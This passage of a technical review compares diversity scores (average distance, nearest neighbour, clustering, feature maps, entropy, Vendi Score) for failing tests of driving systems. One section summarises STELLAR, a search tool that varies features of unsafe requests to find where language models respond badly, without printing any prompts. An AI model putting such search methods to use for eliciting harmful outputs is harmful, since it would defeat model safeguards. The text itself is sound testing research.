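The average pairwise distance penalises copies, but it also favours tests at the edges of the input space. We can see why by describing each failing road only by its main bend, on a scale from 0 for the sharpest left to 1 for the sharpest right, with a straight road at 0.5. The distance between two roads is the difference between their positions.

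Suppose one generator finds ten failures on a scale from 0 to 1, five on identical left bends at one end and five on identical right bends at the other. Of the 45 pairs, 25 join a left bend to a right bend at distance 1, and the other 20 join identical roads at distance 0, so the average distance is 25/45 = 0.556. Another generator finds ten failures spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and its average is only 0.407. The first generator gets the higher score even though it found only two kinds of road and the second found ten.

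A copy at one end of the scale is at distance 1 from every test at the other end, while a test in the middle is never more than 0.5 from any other. If one of the five copies at 0 moved to 0.5, the set would gain a new kind of failure. But that test's total distance from the other nine would fall from 5 to 4.5, and the average distance between tests would drop from 0.556 to 0.544.

Adding a failure can also lower the average. Two failures at 0 and 1 have an average distance of 1. If the generator then produces a third at 0.5, in which the car leaves its lane on a straight road, the pairwise distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average falls to 0.667. An engineer would probably find the straight-road failure the most interesting of the three.

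The general rule follows from the definition. If n tests have an average distance A, and a new test lies at a mean distance m from them, the new average is

A′ = ((n − 1)A + 2m) / (n + 1)

This is lower than A whenever m is lower than A. If a tool were ranked by the average, its developer could therefore raise the tool's score by discarding the straight-road failure.

The same thing happens with more features. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a unit square, four at each corner, and get an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible for 16 points. A spread-out arrangement scores 0.71, as does a regular four-by-four grid. If the square's axes represented the sharpness of a bend and the length of the straight before it, the highest-scoring set would contain only the four most extreme combinations.

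Average distance is particularly risky when a generator uses it to choose its tests. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that maximising the average pushes the points to the boundary and leaves the middle empty. Using a poor score during the search affects what the generator finds, whereas using it only at the end of a campaign only distorts the report of what was found.

### What the median and the nearest neighbour change

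The table applies the four scores to sets of failures on the bend scale.

| Positions of the failing tests | Average | Median | Nearest neighbour | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0.556 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine at 0, one at 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ten spaced evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.407 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.778 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.833 |

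Using the median distance between tests keeps a single odd test from distorting the score. Suppose nine failures all lie at distance 1 from one another, and a tenth, perhaps caused by a simulator glitch, lies at distance 100 from each of them. The tenth failure raises the average distance from 1 to 20.8, but the median stays at 1.

In the table, though, the median makes the average's main error worse. It gives five copies at each end the highest possible score, three times that of the evenly spaced set. The median can also change sharply when a single test moves. With six tests at 0 and four at 1, 24 of the 45 distances are 1, so the median is 1. Moving one test from the smaller group to the larger leaves 21 distances of 1, and the median drops to 0, while the average only drops from 0.533 to 0.467.

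Near-copies could have lowered WOGAN's median in this way in the 2022 comparison with Frenetic and random search. If 23 of the roughly 31 failing roads in a run were near-copies of one another, they would form 253 of the 465 pairs, and the median would be one of the small distances between them, however varied the other eight roads were. In a large set, this happens once about 71% of the failures are near-copies of one another, because they then form about 0.71 squared, or roughly half, of the pairs.

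The nearest-neighbour score corrects the ranking of the two main examples. Five copies at each end score 0 because every test has an identical partner, while the evenly spaced tests score 0.111. The score also ranks the four-by-four grid (0.333) above the piled-up corners (0).

But it uses only each test's distance to its closest neighbour, so it cannot distinguish one large group of copies from many small ones. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare the sum of these distances for two sets of 16 points. One set has 15 copies in a corner and a single point 0.1 away, which gives a sum of 0.1. The other has two points at each of eight different locations, but its sum is 0. Likewise, nine identical tests and one distant test score 0.1 in the table, almost as much as ten evenly spaced tests.

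The nearest-neighbour score also falls as a set grows, because the tests become more crowded. For random tests on a line of length 1, its expected value is 0.33 for two tests, 0.055 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. A generator that found ten times as many failures of equal variety would therefore score far lower. In the last two rows of the table, adding the straight-road failure lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, a larger drop than in the average.

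Mironov and Prokhorenkova find the nearest-neighbour sum unreliable for comparing two finished sets, but they consider it a suitable target for optimisation. For a fixed number of tests, raising the sum means moving the closest tests apart, which spreads them out.

They reach the same conclusion about "energy", the negative of the average of 1/dᵢⱼ or a power of it. Very small distances dominate this average, so optimising the score pushes near-copies apart. A single exact duplicate makes the score minus infinity, however varied the other tests are.

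### Three axioms for a diversity score

From counterexamples like these, Mironov and Prokhorenkova derived three axioms, or requirements, for any score computed from pairwise distances:

- Monotonicity: if at least one distance increases and none decreases, the score must increase.
- Uniqueness: if two sets differ in only one test, and that test is a duplicate in one set but new in the other, the set with the new test must score higher.
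- Continuity: very small changes in the distances must produce only small changes in the score.

Continuity matters because failing roads from a generator are more often near-copies than exact copies. Without this axiom, a score could first count the distinct tests in each set and use the average distance only to break ties, and it would still satisfy monotonicity and uniqueness. But if each of the ten roads piled up at the two ends shifted very slightly, all ten would count as distinct, and the tie-break would again rank them above the evenly spaced set. Continuity prevents this by extending the penalty for duplicates to near-duplicates.

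The average meets monotonicity and continuity. It fails uniqueness, as it did when the copy moved from 0 to 0.5 and the score fell.

Sparseness and the nearest-neighbour score both satisfy only continuity. If the distances between three tests are 2, 2 and 1, increasing the 1 to 2 does not change any test's farthest distance, so sparseness stays the same. Two pairs of duplicates have a nearest-neighbour score of 0, even if the pairs move further apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova do not assess the median, but it also satisfies only continuity. Increasing the largest of several distances may not change the median, and moving one of the five copies at 0 to 0.5 reduces the median from 1 to 0.5.

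None of the 14 measures that they reviewed meets all three axioms, including several based on determinants and eigenvalues. To prove that the axioms are compatible, they constructed two measures that do. One looks at groups of every size k, from two tests up to the whole set. For each size, it finds the group whose pairwise distances have the largest product, and then it adds up these products:

V = Σₖ max over groups K of size k of (Π dᵢⱼ for all pairs in K)

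A group that contains two identical tests has a product of 0, so duplicates add nothing. Five copies at each end of the bend scale score 1, because every group of three or more contains duplicates. The ten evenly spaced tests score about 1.26. Adding the straight-road failure to failures at 0 and 1 raises the score from 1 to 1.25.

For each threshold t, the other measure finds the largest group of tests that are all at least t apart, breaking ties by choosing the group with the largest total distance. It then integrates that total over all values of t.

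Both measures are NP-hard to compute. A program that could calculate either one quickly could also solve the maximum-clique problem, for which no known method is fast on every large input. Mironov and Prokhorenkova left open whether any measure that is practical to compute meets all three axioms.

The time needed to check every group of failing tests depends on the number of failures, and many campaigns find only a few. Eight failing tests form 247 groups of two or more. With 31, there are about two billion groups, which is slow but possible to check, and with 300 there are far too many.

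The axioms are also open to dispute. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any score with uniqueness and continuity must ignore which tests have duplicates. Such a score therefore gives the same value to a set with five failures at each end and a set with nine at one end and one at the other. This is right for recording which kinds of failure a campaign found, since both sets contain the same two, but less clearly right for judging the generator. A generator that finds a kind of failure once in ten failures may well miss it next time. The average distance reflects this difference, at 0.556 for the even split and 0.2 for the uneven one.

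The axioms apply only to sets of equal size, and two campaigns rarely find the same number of failures. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (Dowden, 2018) also covers sets that grow. One of its axioms requires the score to rise when a set gains a new item and to stay the same when it gains a duplicate. The average breaks this rule in the straight-road example.

Dowden constructs measures that obey it by building up from smaller sets:

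D(S) = f(S) + max D(T), where T is S with one item removed

For two items, D is their distance. The function f can be the harmonic mean of all the distances in the set, with a value of 0 if any two items coincide. Failures at 0 and 1 score 1. Adding the straight-road failure gives an f of 3/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.6, so the score rises to 1.6. Adding a copy of an existing failure instead gives an f of 0, so the score stays at 1.

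Dowden's axioms imply the three that Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed, so these recursive measures satisfy all three, although Mironov and Prokhorenkova's review does not include the measures. Calculating them directly also requires going through every subset.

Dowden was not fully satisfied with these measures either. Three items at distances 0.5, 1 and 1.5 score 2.32, while three items all at distance 1 score 2. Both sets have the same total distance, and Dowden argues that the evenly separated set should count as more diverse.

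### When an average is still useful

The average has practical advantages over the measures that avoid its faults. It needs 465 distances for 31 failing tests and 44,850 for 300, which are quick to compute if they are distances between inputs. It also needs no threshold or grid, whereas a score based on clusters or cells can change with the threshold or grid the tester chooses.

The average pairwise distance is also easy to interpret, because it is the expected distance between two different failures picked at random from the set. If two generators draw failures independently from the same distribution, one that finds 31 failures has the same expected average as one that finds nine. Sparseness would tend to be higher for the larger set, and the nearest-neighbour score would tend to be higher for the smaller one.

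To avoid being misled, a tester can report the number of failures and a histogram of the pairwise distances alongside the average. For the five copies at each end, the histogram has 20 pairs at 0, 25 at 1 and nothing in between, which shows that the set is two groups of identical tests. For the evenly spaced set, it has nine pairs at the smallest distance, eight at the next, and one fewer at each step down to a single pair at distance 1.

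Where there is no room for a plot, it is useful to report the nearest-neighbour score alongside the average distance. A high average with a nearest-neighbour score close to 0 suggests that the failures form groups of near-copies and that the groups are far apart. If two campaigns found different numbers of failures, the tester can draw many random subsets from the larger set, each the size of the smaller set, and compare their mean nearest-neighbour score with the smaller set's score.

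The number of failures matters most when the average distance falls. If the average drops from 1 to 0.667 while the number of failures rises from two to three, the tester can check whether the new failure is a copy or a different one, such as a car leaving its lane on a straight road. Without the count, the drop looks like a loss of diversity.

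## Scores that count clusters or cells of similar failures

A tester can group similar failing tests and count the groups instead of averaging distances. On the bend scale, where 0 is the sharpest left bend and 1 the sharpest right, five identical failures at each end make two groups. Another copy at either end leaves the count at two. A failure on a straight road, at 0.5, adds a third group, although it would lower the average distance.

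The tester still has to decide how similar two failures must be to belong to the same group. A clustering algorithm forms the groups from the failures, while a feature map defines them beforehand as the cells of a grid. To put the number of groups in context, published scores divide it by a total, but they use quite different totals.

### Greedy clustering

Peltomäki and Porres use a simple greedy procedure. Two tests count as similar if their similarity is at least a chosen threshold B. The procedure works as follows:

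1. Write each test as a list of numbers and sort the lists in dictionary order, by the first number, then by the second where the first numbers are equal, and so on. This makes the result reproducible.
2. Put the first test in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next test and go through the existing clusters in the order in which they formed. Add the test to the first cluster in which it is similar to every member.
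4. If no cluster qualifies, start a new one. Return to step 3 until no tests are left.

Suppose five failures lie at 0, 0.06, 0.12, 0.5 and 0.55 on the bend scale, and two failures are similar if they are at most 0.1 apart. The failure at 0 starts the first cluster, and the one at 0.06 joins it. The failure at 0.12 is within 0.1 of the one at 0.06 but not of the one at 0, so it starts a second cluster. The failure at 0.5 starts a third, and the one at 0.55 joins it.

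Any two tests in the same cluster are similar, but tests in different clusters may be similar too. In the example, 0.06 and 0.12 are in different clusters, although they are as close together as 0 and 0.06.

The diversity score of a set T with k clusters is the number of clusters divided by the number of tests:

D(T) = k / |T|

The five failures above score 3/5 = 0.6. If every test has its own cluster, the score is 1.

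With several features, adding a test can even reduce the number of clusters. Suppose each test consists of three numbers, and two tests are similar if no number differs by more than 10. The procedure puts (0, 6, 0) and (2, 12, 6) in one cluster, and (3, 18, 0) and (4, 0, 0) in a cluster each. If the generator also finds (1, 9, −6), this test joins (0, 6, 0) in the first cluster, and (2, 12, 6) no longer fits there because its third number differs from the new test's by 12. It forms a cluster with (3, 18, 0) instead, and (4, 0, 0) now fits into the first cluster, so the number of clusters falls from three to two.

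### Threshold, set size and number of dimensions

The threshold can change the score greatly. For the ten failures spaced evenly from 0 to 1, with similarity defined as 1 minus the distance, a threshold of 0.9 puts each failure in its own cluster, and the set scores 1. At 0.85, neighbours pair up and the score is 0.5. At 0.5, only two clusters remain and the score is 0.2, the same as for a set with five copies at each end.

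The same threshold can also be loose under one similarity measure and strict under another. Peltomäki and Porres used a threshold of 0.9 in all their experiments. Their 300 randomly sampled lane-keeping roads, each with five curvature values, fell into about 50 clusters. On the automatic transmission, nearly every one of 1,500 random tests formed its own cluster. A tester can repeat the clustering at several thresholds to see whether the ranking of two generators stays the same.

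The score also tends to fall as a set grows. If a car can fail on 40 clusters of roads, a generator that finds one failure in each scores 1. If it then finds 360 more failures in the same clusters, its score drops to 0.1, although it still covers all 40. Peltomäki and Porres point out that the score typically tends to 0, so they compare it with the score of an equally large random sample. Because the score divides by the number of tests, a developer can also raise a tool's score by discarding copies.

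The plain number of clusters avoids this, and Peltomäki and Porres appear to have used it for failing tests. They define the diversity of the failures as the average of k/|T|, the ratio of clusters to tests, which cannot exceed 1, but their results go up to 451.4.

A different problem arises when tests have many dimensions. For their signal tests, Peltomäki and Porres estimate that a random test has a chance of 0.05 of matching a given test in one coordinate. It must match in all D coordinates to be similar, which has a probability of about 0.05ᴰ. If a generator has already found K mutually dissimilar tests, the next random test is dissimilar to all of them with probability

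1 − K · 0.05ᴰ

An F-16 test has three coordinates (the starting roll, pitch and yaw), so with K = 1,500 the probability is 1 − 1,500 × 0.000125 = 0.8125. A transmission test has 12 (six throttle values and six brake values), so with the same K the probability is within a trillionth of 1.

The estimate also suggests that the experiments used the signal similarity formula as printed, 1 − 2 max |xᵢ − yᵢ|. Under this formula, two scaled values match at a threshold of 0.9 if they differ by at most 0.05. That is a window of 0.1 on a scale of length 2, or 5%, as in the estimate. With ½ in place of the 2, the window would be 20% and the estimate for the F-16 would be negative. The printed formula gives an average estimate of 0.91 over K from 0 to 1,500, close to the measured score of 0.922 for random sampling.

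In 12 dimensions, two tests count as different even if they differ in only one coordinate. If a generator repeats a failing transmission test but changes the throttle from 50 to 53 for five seconds, the copy starts a new cluster. Random sampling and WOGAN both scored 1.000 on three of the transmission requirements, so the score did not distinguish them on those requirements.

The largest result was on one of these requirements, where random samples contained 4.2 clusters of failing tests on average and WOGAN's contained 451.4. Practically every test in WOGAN's samples had its own cluster, so 451.4 must be close to the number of failing tests. Peltomäki and Porres conclude that WOGAN typically finds "a significantly higher number of faults", but on this requirement the clustering adds almost nothing to a count of failures.

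The lane-keeping results are more informative because their clusters are coarser. In samples of 300 roads with five curvature values, WOGAN's failures formed 7.7 clusters and random sampling's formed 5.3. With nine curvature values, the counts were 14.3 and 7.0. WOGAN could form more clusters and still have the lower median distance reported in the 2022 comparison, because near-copies reduce the median distance without changing the number of clusters.

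### Feature maps and the SBFT 2023 competition

A feature map measures the diversity of failures without computing distances between tests. The tester chooses a few features, divides the range of each into intervals, and places every failure in the cell that matches its values. The score is the number of filled cells, which never falls when a generator finds another failure. Empty cells show which combinations of values are missing, although some combinations may be impossible.

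The map in the 2023 competition for lane-keeping tests had four features. Biagiola and colleagues took two from the road and two from the car's behaviour:

- direction coverage, or how many directions the road covers
- maximum curvature, which is higher the tighter the sharpest turn
- the standard deviation of the steering angle
- the mean lateral position, which measures how close the car drove to the edges of the lane

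With ten intervals per feature, the map had 10,000 cells. As in 2021, the organisers considered only the 30 metres of road on either side of the point where the car left its lane.

They did not divide the number of filled cells by 10,000, since nobody knows how many cells a failure can reach. For each driving system, they counted the cells that all the tools together had filled in all their runs. A tool's score for one run was its own filled cells divided by this total:

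coverage = cells filled by the tool in this run / cells filled by all tools in all runs

The score therefore depends on which other tools are in the comparison. If a tool fills ten cells and all the tools together fill 100, it scores 0.1. Adding a tool that fills 100 other cells halves this to 0.05, even though the first tool has found the same failures.

When a new competitor raises the total number of cells on a single driving system, every existing tool's score shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But the final ranking added the scores from two systems, so a new competitor can reverse the order of two existing tools. Suppose the totals are 100 cells on the first system and 50 on the second. Tool A fills 12 and 2 cells and scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, while tool B fills 4 and 5 cells and scores 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. If a new competitor raises the first total to 200, A's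 score falls to 0.10 and B's to 0.12, so B now ranks higher.

Six tools took part, and each tested two driving systems. BeamNG.AI is the simulator's built-in driver. DAVE-2 is a neural network that learned to steer from camera images by imitating BeamNG.AI driving in the centre of the lane. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. For DAVE-2, the limits were 25 km/h and 10%. Each run lasted three hours, and the organisers ran every tool six times on BeamNG.AI and five times on DAVE-2. The table gives averages per run.

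| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Coverage, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Coverage, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 0.138 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 0.091 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

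The organisers must have swapped the two coverage columns by mistake. In their version, WOGAN has higher coverage than EvoMBT on DAVE-2, although WOGAN found only two failures there in five runs and EvoMBT found seven. The scale on their plot of DAVE-2 coverage also ends at 0.10, below the 0.138 they list for CRAG on DAVE-2. The swap does not change the final scores, which are sums of the two columns, but it undermines the organisers' explanation that WOGAN came third because of its performance on DAVE-2.

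With the columns in the correct order, coverage follows the number of failures very closely. On both driving systems, the tools rank in the same order by coverage as by number of failures. On DAVE-2, every tool's coverage is between 0.014 and 0.015 times its number of failures. On BeamNG.AI, it is about 0.003 times the number of failures.

Biagiola and colleagues interpret the similar trends as a sign that the tools found quite diverse failures. The map may also have been too fine to detect repetition. Spirale found a single failure in its five runs on DAVE-2, so its coverage of 0.003 implies that all the tools together filled roughly 70 cells. CRAG's coverage of 0.085 then means that its six failures per run filled about six cells. Nearly every failure fell in a separate cell, as expected with 73 failures on a map of 10,000 cells.

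Two nearly identical failing tests can also fill two cells if they fall on either side of a cell boundary, and with four features, a small change can cross a boundary in any of them. The score gives two neighbouring cells as much credit as two cells in opposite corners of the map. The 2022 map had only 100 cells and separated diversity from quantity better. AmbieGen beat WOGAN on that map with far fewer failures.

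### Counting patterns of events before a crash

Humeniuk and colleagues, who developed the highway-testing tool Dynasto, cluster crashes by the events that led up to them. Their simulated highway has two lanes and one other car, and the clustering takes four steps:

1. At each time step, record a code for what happened. For example, 6 means that the other car cut in ahead, 7 that it slowed down in the same lane, 0 that nothing notable happened, and 999 that the cars collided.
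2. Calculate the edit distance d between every two sequences of codes.
3. Link each crash to a fixed number of the crashes most similar to it, with a weight of 1/(1 + d), so that closer pairs have stronger links.
4. Apply the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

The researchers chose the number of links by adjusting the settings until the algorithm's groups matched the labels on about 100 scenarios in seven clusters. This bases the threshold on human judgement, unlike a similarity threshold of 0.9.

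The codes have some weaknesses. Because there is one code per time step, waiting three steps longer between a cut-in and the braking adds three zeros, which increase the edit distance as much as three different manoeuvres would. When two events coincide, the researchers add their codes. The sum is 13 both when the other car cuts in and brakes (6 + 7) and when it leaves the lane ahead and brakes in the other lane (5 + 8), so the clustering could confuse these two opposite manoeuvres.

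Humeniuk and colleagues preferred Leiden partly because it assigns every crash to a cluster, whereas methods that look for dense groups often leave many outliers for people to inspect. But a one-off crash, which might be the most interesting one, is also linked to its nearest neighbours, so Leiden will probably put it in their cluster.

Dynasto first trains the other car to provoke crashes, then replays its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. The researchers gave each method 4,000 simulated runs and repeated every experiment at least ten times. Dynasto found about 50% more clusters of similar failures than the trained car alone, and about 20% more than a version that searched for manoeuvres and starting conditions together.

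Counting clusters also changed the conclusion about evolutionary and random search, the two methods the researchers used to choose the starting conditions. On one of the two driving controllers, evolutionary search found 31% more failures than random search. Across both controllers, it found only about 10% more clusters, and that difference was not statistically significant. Many of the additional failures must have repeated known patterns.

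Humeniuk and colleagues report the number of clusters without dividing it by a total. A method's count therefore does not depend on the other methods in the comparison, but a count of 12 clusters does not show what share of the known patterns the method found. If another method finds ten clusters, the two counts also do not show whether those ten are among the 12.

### Coverage and entropy across pooled clusters

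Researchers can get a total by pooling the failures from every method and clustering them once. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool that divides its tests between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The tool uses the fast simulator when a classifier predicts that the two would probably agree on a scenario's outcome.

The researchers compared SimFusion with three alternatives. Two used only one of the simulators. The third used a surrogate, a model that predicts how dangerous a scenario will be, and skipped the detailed simulation when the prediction was clear enough. The researchers ran all four approaches six times in each of three driving scenarios and counted only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

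To measure diversity, the researchers described each failure by features such as the smallest distance between the road users, the car's top speed and its hardest braking. They clustered the pooled failures with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups. An approach's coverage is the share of these clusters that contain at least one of its failures.

The full set of clusters therefore includes only failures that at least one of the four approaches found. SimFusion reached 100% coverage in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in, but all four approaches may have missed other kinds of failure, which a tester would have to estimate by other means. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated points outside every cluster. The researchers set the minimum cluster size to three in two scenarios and six in the third, so a kind of failure that occurred only twice could not form a cluster.

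Coverage gives a cluster with one failure as much weight as a cluster with a hundred. The researchers therefore also measured entropy, which is higher when the failures are spread more evenly. If pⱼ is the share of an approach's failures in cluster j, and m is the number of clusters, the normalised entropy is

E = −(Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln m

Normalized entropy is 1 if all m clusters hold equal shares of the failures and 0 if one cluster holds them all. If a generator finds 100 failures across 20 clusters, with 81 in one cluster and one in each of the others, its coverage is 100% but its normalized entropy is only 0.35.

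The entropy depends on which clusters are included in m. If a generator's failures are split equally between two of the 20 clusters, its entropy is 0.23 when m is 20, but 1, the highest possible, when m includes only the clusters that the generator reached.

The results for emergency braking, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, show how far coverage and entropy can diverge.

| Approach | Failures per run | Coverage (%) | Entropy (%) |
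|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 16.7 | 23 | 64 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76.2 | 60 | 80 |
| Surrogate | 164.0 | 11 | 91 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 94 | 43 |

The surrogate approach has the lowest coverage, at 11% of the clusters, and the highest entropy, at 91%. Its entropy could not be that high if m were the number of all clusters, so m must be the number that each approach reached. The surrogate's failures were spread evenly over a few clusters, while SimFusion's were spread unevenly over nearly all of them. A reader who saw only the entropy would probably conclude that the surrogate found the most varied failures.

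Finding more failures does not guarantee reaching more clusters. The surrogate found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but reached less than a fifth as many clusters.

Sorokin and colleagues conclude that SimFusion has the highest failure diversity overall. This holds for coverage, where it led in all three scenarios, but not for entropy, where it averaged 45%, compared with 53% for the detailed simulator alone and 51% for the surrogate. SimFusion supplied about half of the braking failures in the pool. HDBSCAN finds dense groups, so the approach with the most failures has the most influence on where the clusters lie, which may have helped SimFusion's coverage.

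### Equal-sized samples of failures

Researchers also use the same measures for applications built on language models. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for requests that such an application handles badly. The tool varies features of a request, such as its topic, politeness and spelling mistakes. A language model turns each combination into text, and evolutionary search favours the combinations that led to worse responses. The researchers tested six language models on unsafe requests and two in-car assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW, on requests for places to visit.

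They pooled the failures from all approaches and let the silhouette method choose the number of clusters. For each failure, this method compares the average distance a to the other members of its cluster with the average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A failure with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 has a value of 0.75. The researchers chose the number of clusters with the highest average value, so they did not have to set a threshold by hand. They repeated the clustering ten times and averaged the coverage.

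STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the other approaches on average, but it did not always reach more clusters. In the tests with unsafe requests, random search had higher coverage on four of the six models, for example 89% against 79% on DeepSeek-V2-16B. The two tied on GPT-4o, and STELLAR led by 98% to 96% on GPT-5-Chat. Random search reached its clusters with fewer failures, so STELLAR's failures must have been more concentrated. In the open-source navigation assistant, every approach reached 100% coverage with two of the three models, so coverage could not be used to rank them there.

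Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues made diversity an aim of the search in a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). The new version, STELLAR-D, keeps an archive of failures and rewards new requests for being far from it. It also regularly replaces some of the weakest requests with random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and takes the one farthest from the archive.

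The researchers also changed the measurement in the follow-up. They again pooled all the failures, represented each request and its response by an embedding, and clustered the embeddings once. For each configuration, they then took the smallest number of failures that any approach had found and randomly sampled that many from every approach, so an approach could no longer gain coverage just by finding more failures. They repeated the sampling 20 times and averaged the coverage and entropy.

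The table shows the unsafe requests to GPT-4o as an example, and the averages over all five applications in the study. The combinatorial approach systematically covers combinations of four features.

| Approach | Failures per run, GPT-4o | Coverage, GPT-4o (%) | Average coverage (%) | Average entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 216.2 | 58 | 72 | 85 |
| STELLAR-D | 96.3 | 74 | 77 | 88 |
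| STELLAR-DS | 114.4 | 69 | 78 | 89 |
| Combinatorial | 79.0 | 73 | 73 | 84 |
| Random | 77.0 | 76 | 78 | 89 |

STELLAR-DS, which guides the search towards diversity, found about half as many failures as STELLAR on GPT-4o but had considerably higher coverage. On average, it only matched random search on both diversity measures. Random search scored higher on unsafe requests (65% coverage against 58%), while STELLAR-DS scored higher on the two navigation assistants. STELLAR-DS usually found many more failures than random search at a similar level of diversity.

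Equal-sized samples keep differences in set size from distorting the comparison, but the resulting coverage describes only the samples, not the full sets of failures. On GPT-4o, the samples contained only about 70 of STELLAR's 216 failures, and STELLAR's full set may well have reached as many clusters as the others did, or more. Coverage of equal-sized samples is more useful to an engineer who has time to examine only 70 failures, while coverage of the full sets is more useful to one who can process them all.

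Sample size also limits the coverage that any approach can reach. If there are 50 clusters and each sample contains 20 failures, coverage cannot exceed 40%. A difference in coverage between two language models may therefore reflect the number of failures available for each, rather than how varied those failures were.

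## Scores based on entropy, determinants and effective numbers

Counting clusters requires a rule for separating one group of failures from the next. Several other scores avoid that rule by using the similarities between all pairs of tests. For n failing tests, these similarities form an n-by-n matrix S. Its entry sᵢⱼ is the similarity between tests i and j, which is 1 for identical tests and 0 for tests with nothing in common.

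### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues use geometric diversity to score sets of test images. They pass each image through VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise objects, and take the numbers from one of its layers as the image's feature vector. They then rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix V, and compute a determinant:

G = det(V Vᵀ)

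The Gram determinant G is the squared volume of the solid whose edges are the tests' feature vectors. For two tests, it is the squared area of a parallelogram. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is s, then G = 1 − s². Two tests with a similarity of 0 score 1, two with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two identical tests score 0.

In a larger set, a single exact duplicate flattens the solid and makes the score 0, however varied the other tests are. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore delete duplicates first. Near-copies remain a problem, because each new vector of length 1 multiplies G by its squared distance from the space the earlier vectors span. For a test whose similarity to an existing test is 0.99, that factor is at most 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02.

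The factor is never above 1, so adding tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and comparisons make sense only between sets of equal size. The image vectors, however, are not scaled to length 1, and their determinant can grow too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

The score is also 0 whenever there are more tests than features. If a tester describes each road by five curvature values, any set of six failing roads scores 0. If the tester described each road by 74 turning angles instead, sets of up to 74 roads could score above 0.

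### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt a measure that ecologists use to count species. It takes three steps:

1. Fill in the matrix S with a similarity function that gives 1 for identical tests and never produces a matrix with negative eigenvalues.
2. Divide S by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which multiplying the matrix by some list of numbers, not all zero, gives the same list multiplied by λ. These eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can serve as shares.
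3. Calculate the exponential of their entropy, taking 0 ln 0 as 0:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Ten failing tests might form two groups of five, with identical tests inside each group and nothing in common between the groups. Multiplying S/10 by a vector that has 1 for each test in the first group and 0 for the others turns each 1 into 5/10 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue. The second group gives another 0.5, and the remaining eight eigenvalues are 0. The score is exp(0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 2) = 2.

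If nine tests are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the score is exp(0.325) = 1.38. Ten tests with nothing in common would score 10.

The Vendi Score is an "effective number", so a set that scores 2 is as diverse as two completely dissimilar tests. Friedman and Dieng point out that doubling the number of equally common, dissimilar kinds doubles the score. The average dissimilarity of two randomly drawn items rises towards 1 by less with each doubling, from 0.5 for two kinds to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

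The Vendi Score also responds to combinations of features, which the average pairwise distance can miss. Suppose failures differ in whether the bend goes left or right and whether the straight before it is short or long. Two failures have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 otherwise. One set has two failures on left bends after short straights and two on right bends after long straights. Another has one failure for each of the four combinations. The average pairwise distance is 0.667 for both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. The second set is more useful for diagnosis because it separates the effect of the bend from that of the straight.

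Testers still have to choose a scale when they turn distances into similarities. A common conversion is s = exp(−d²/w²), where d is the distance and w sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Two roads at distance 0.5 have a score of 1.42 if w is 1, but almost exactly 2 if w is 0.2. Choosing w is much like choosing a clustering threshold, though its effect is gradual.

### When the rare failure is the dangerous one

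The two sets of ten both contain two kinds of failure, yet one scores 2 and the other 1.38. This matters if the car brushes the edge of its lane in nine failures and drives into oncoming traffic in the tenth. An engineer most needs to see the tenth, but it adds only 0.38 to the score of 1 that the other nine would get alone. With 99 mild failures, it would add only 0.06.

A set can even score lower than one with fewer kinds of failure. A set with eight identical failures and one each of two other kinds scores 1.89, while a set split evenly between two kinds scores 2. Duplicates can also raise or lower the score. In the set with nine failures of one kind and one of another, adding a copy of the common failure lowers the score from 1.38 to 1.36, while adding a copy of the rare one raises it to 1.61.

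Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, address this imbalance with a family of scores of different order q:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

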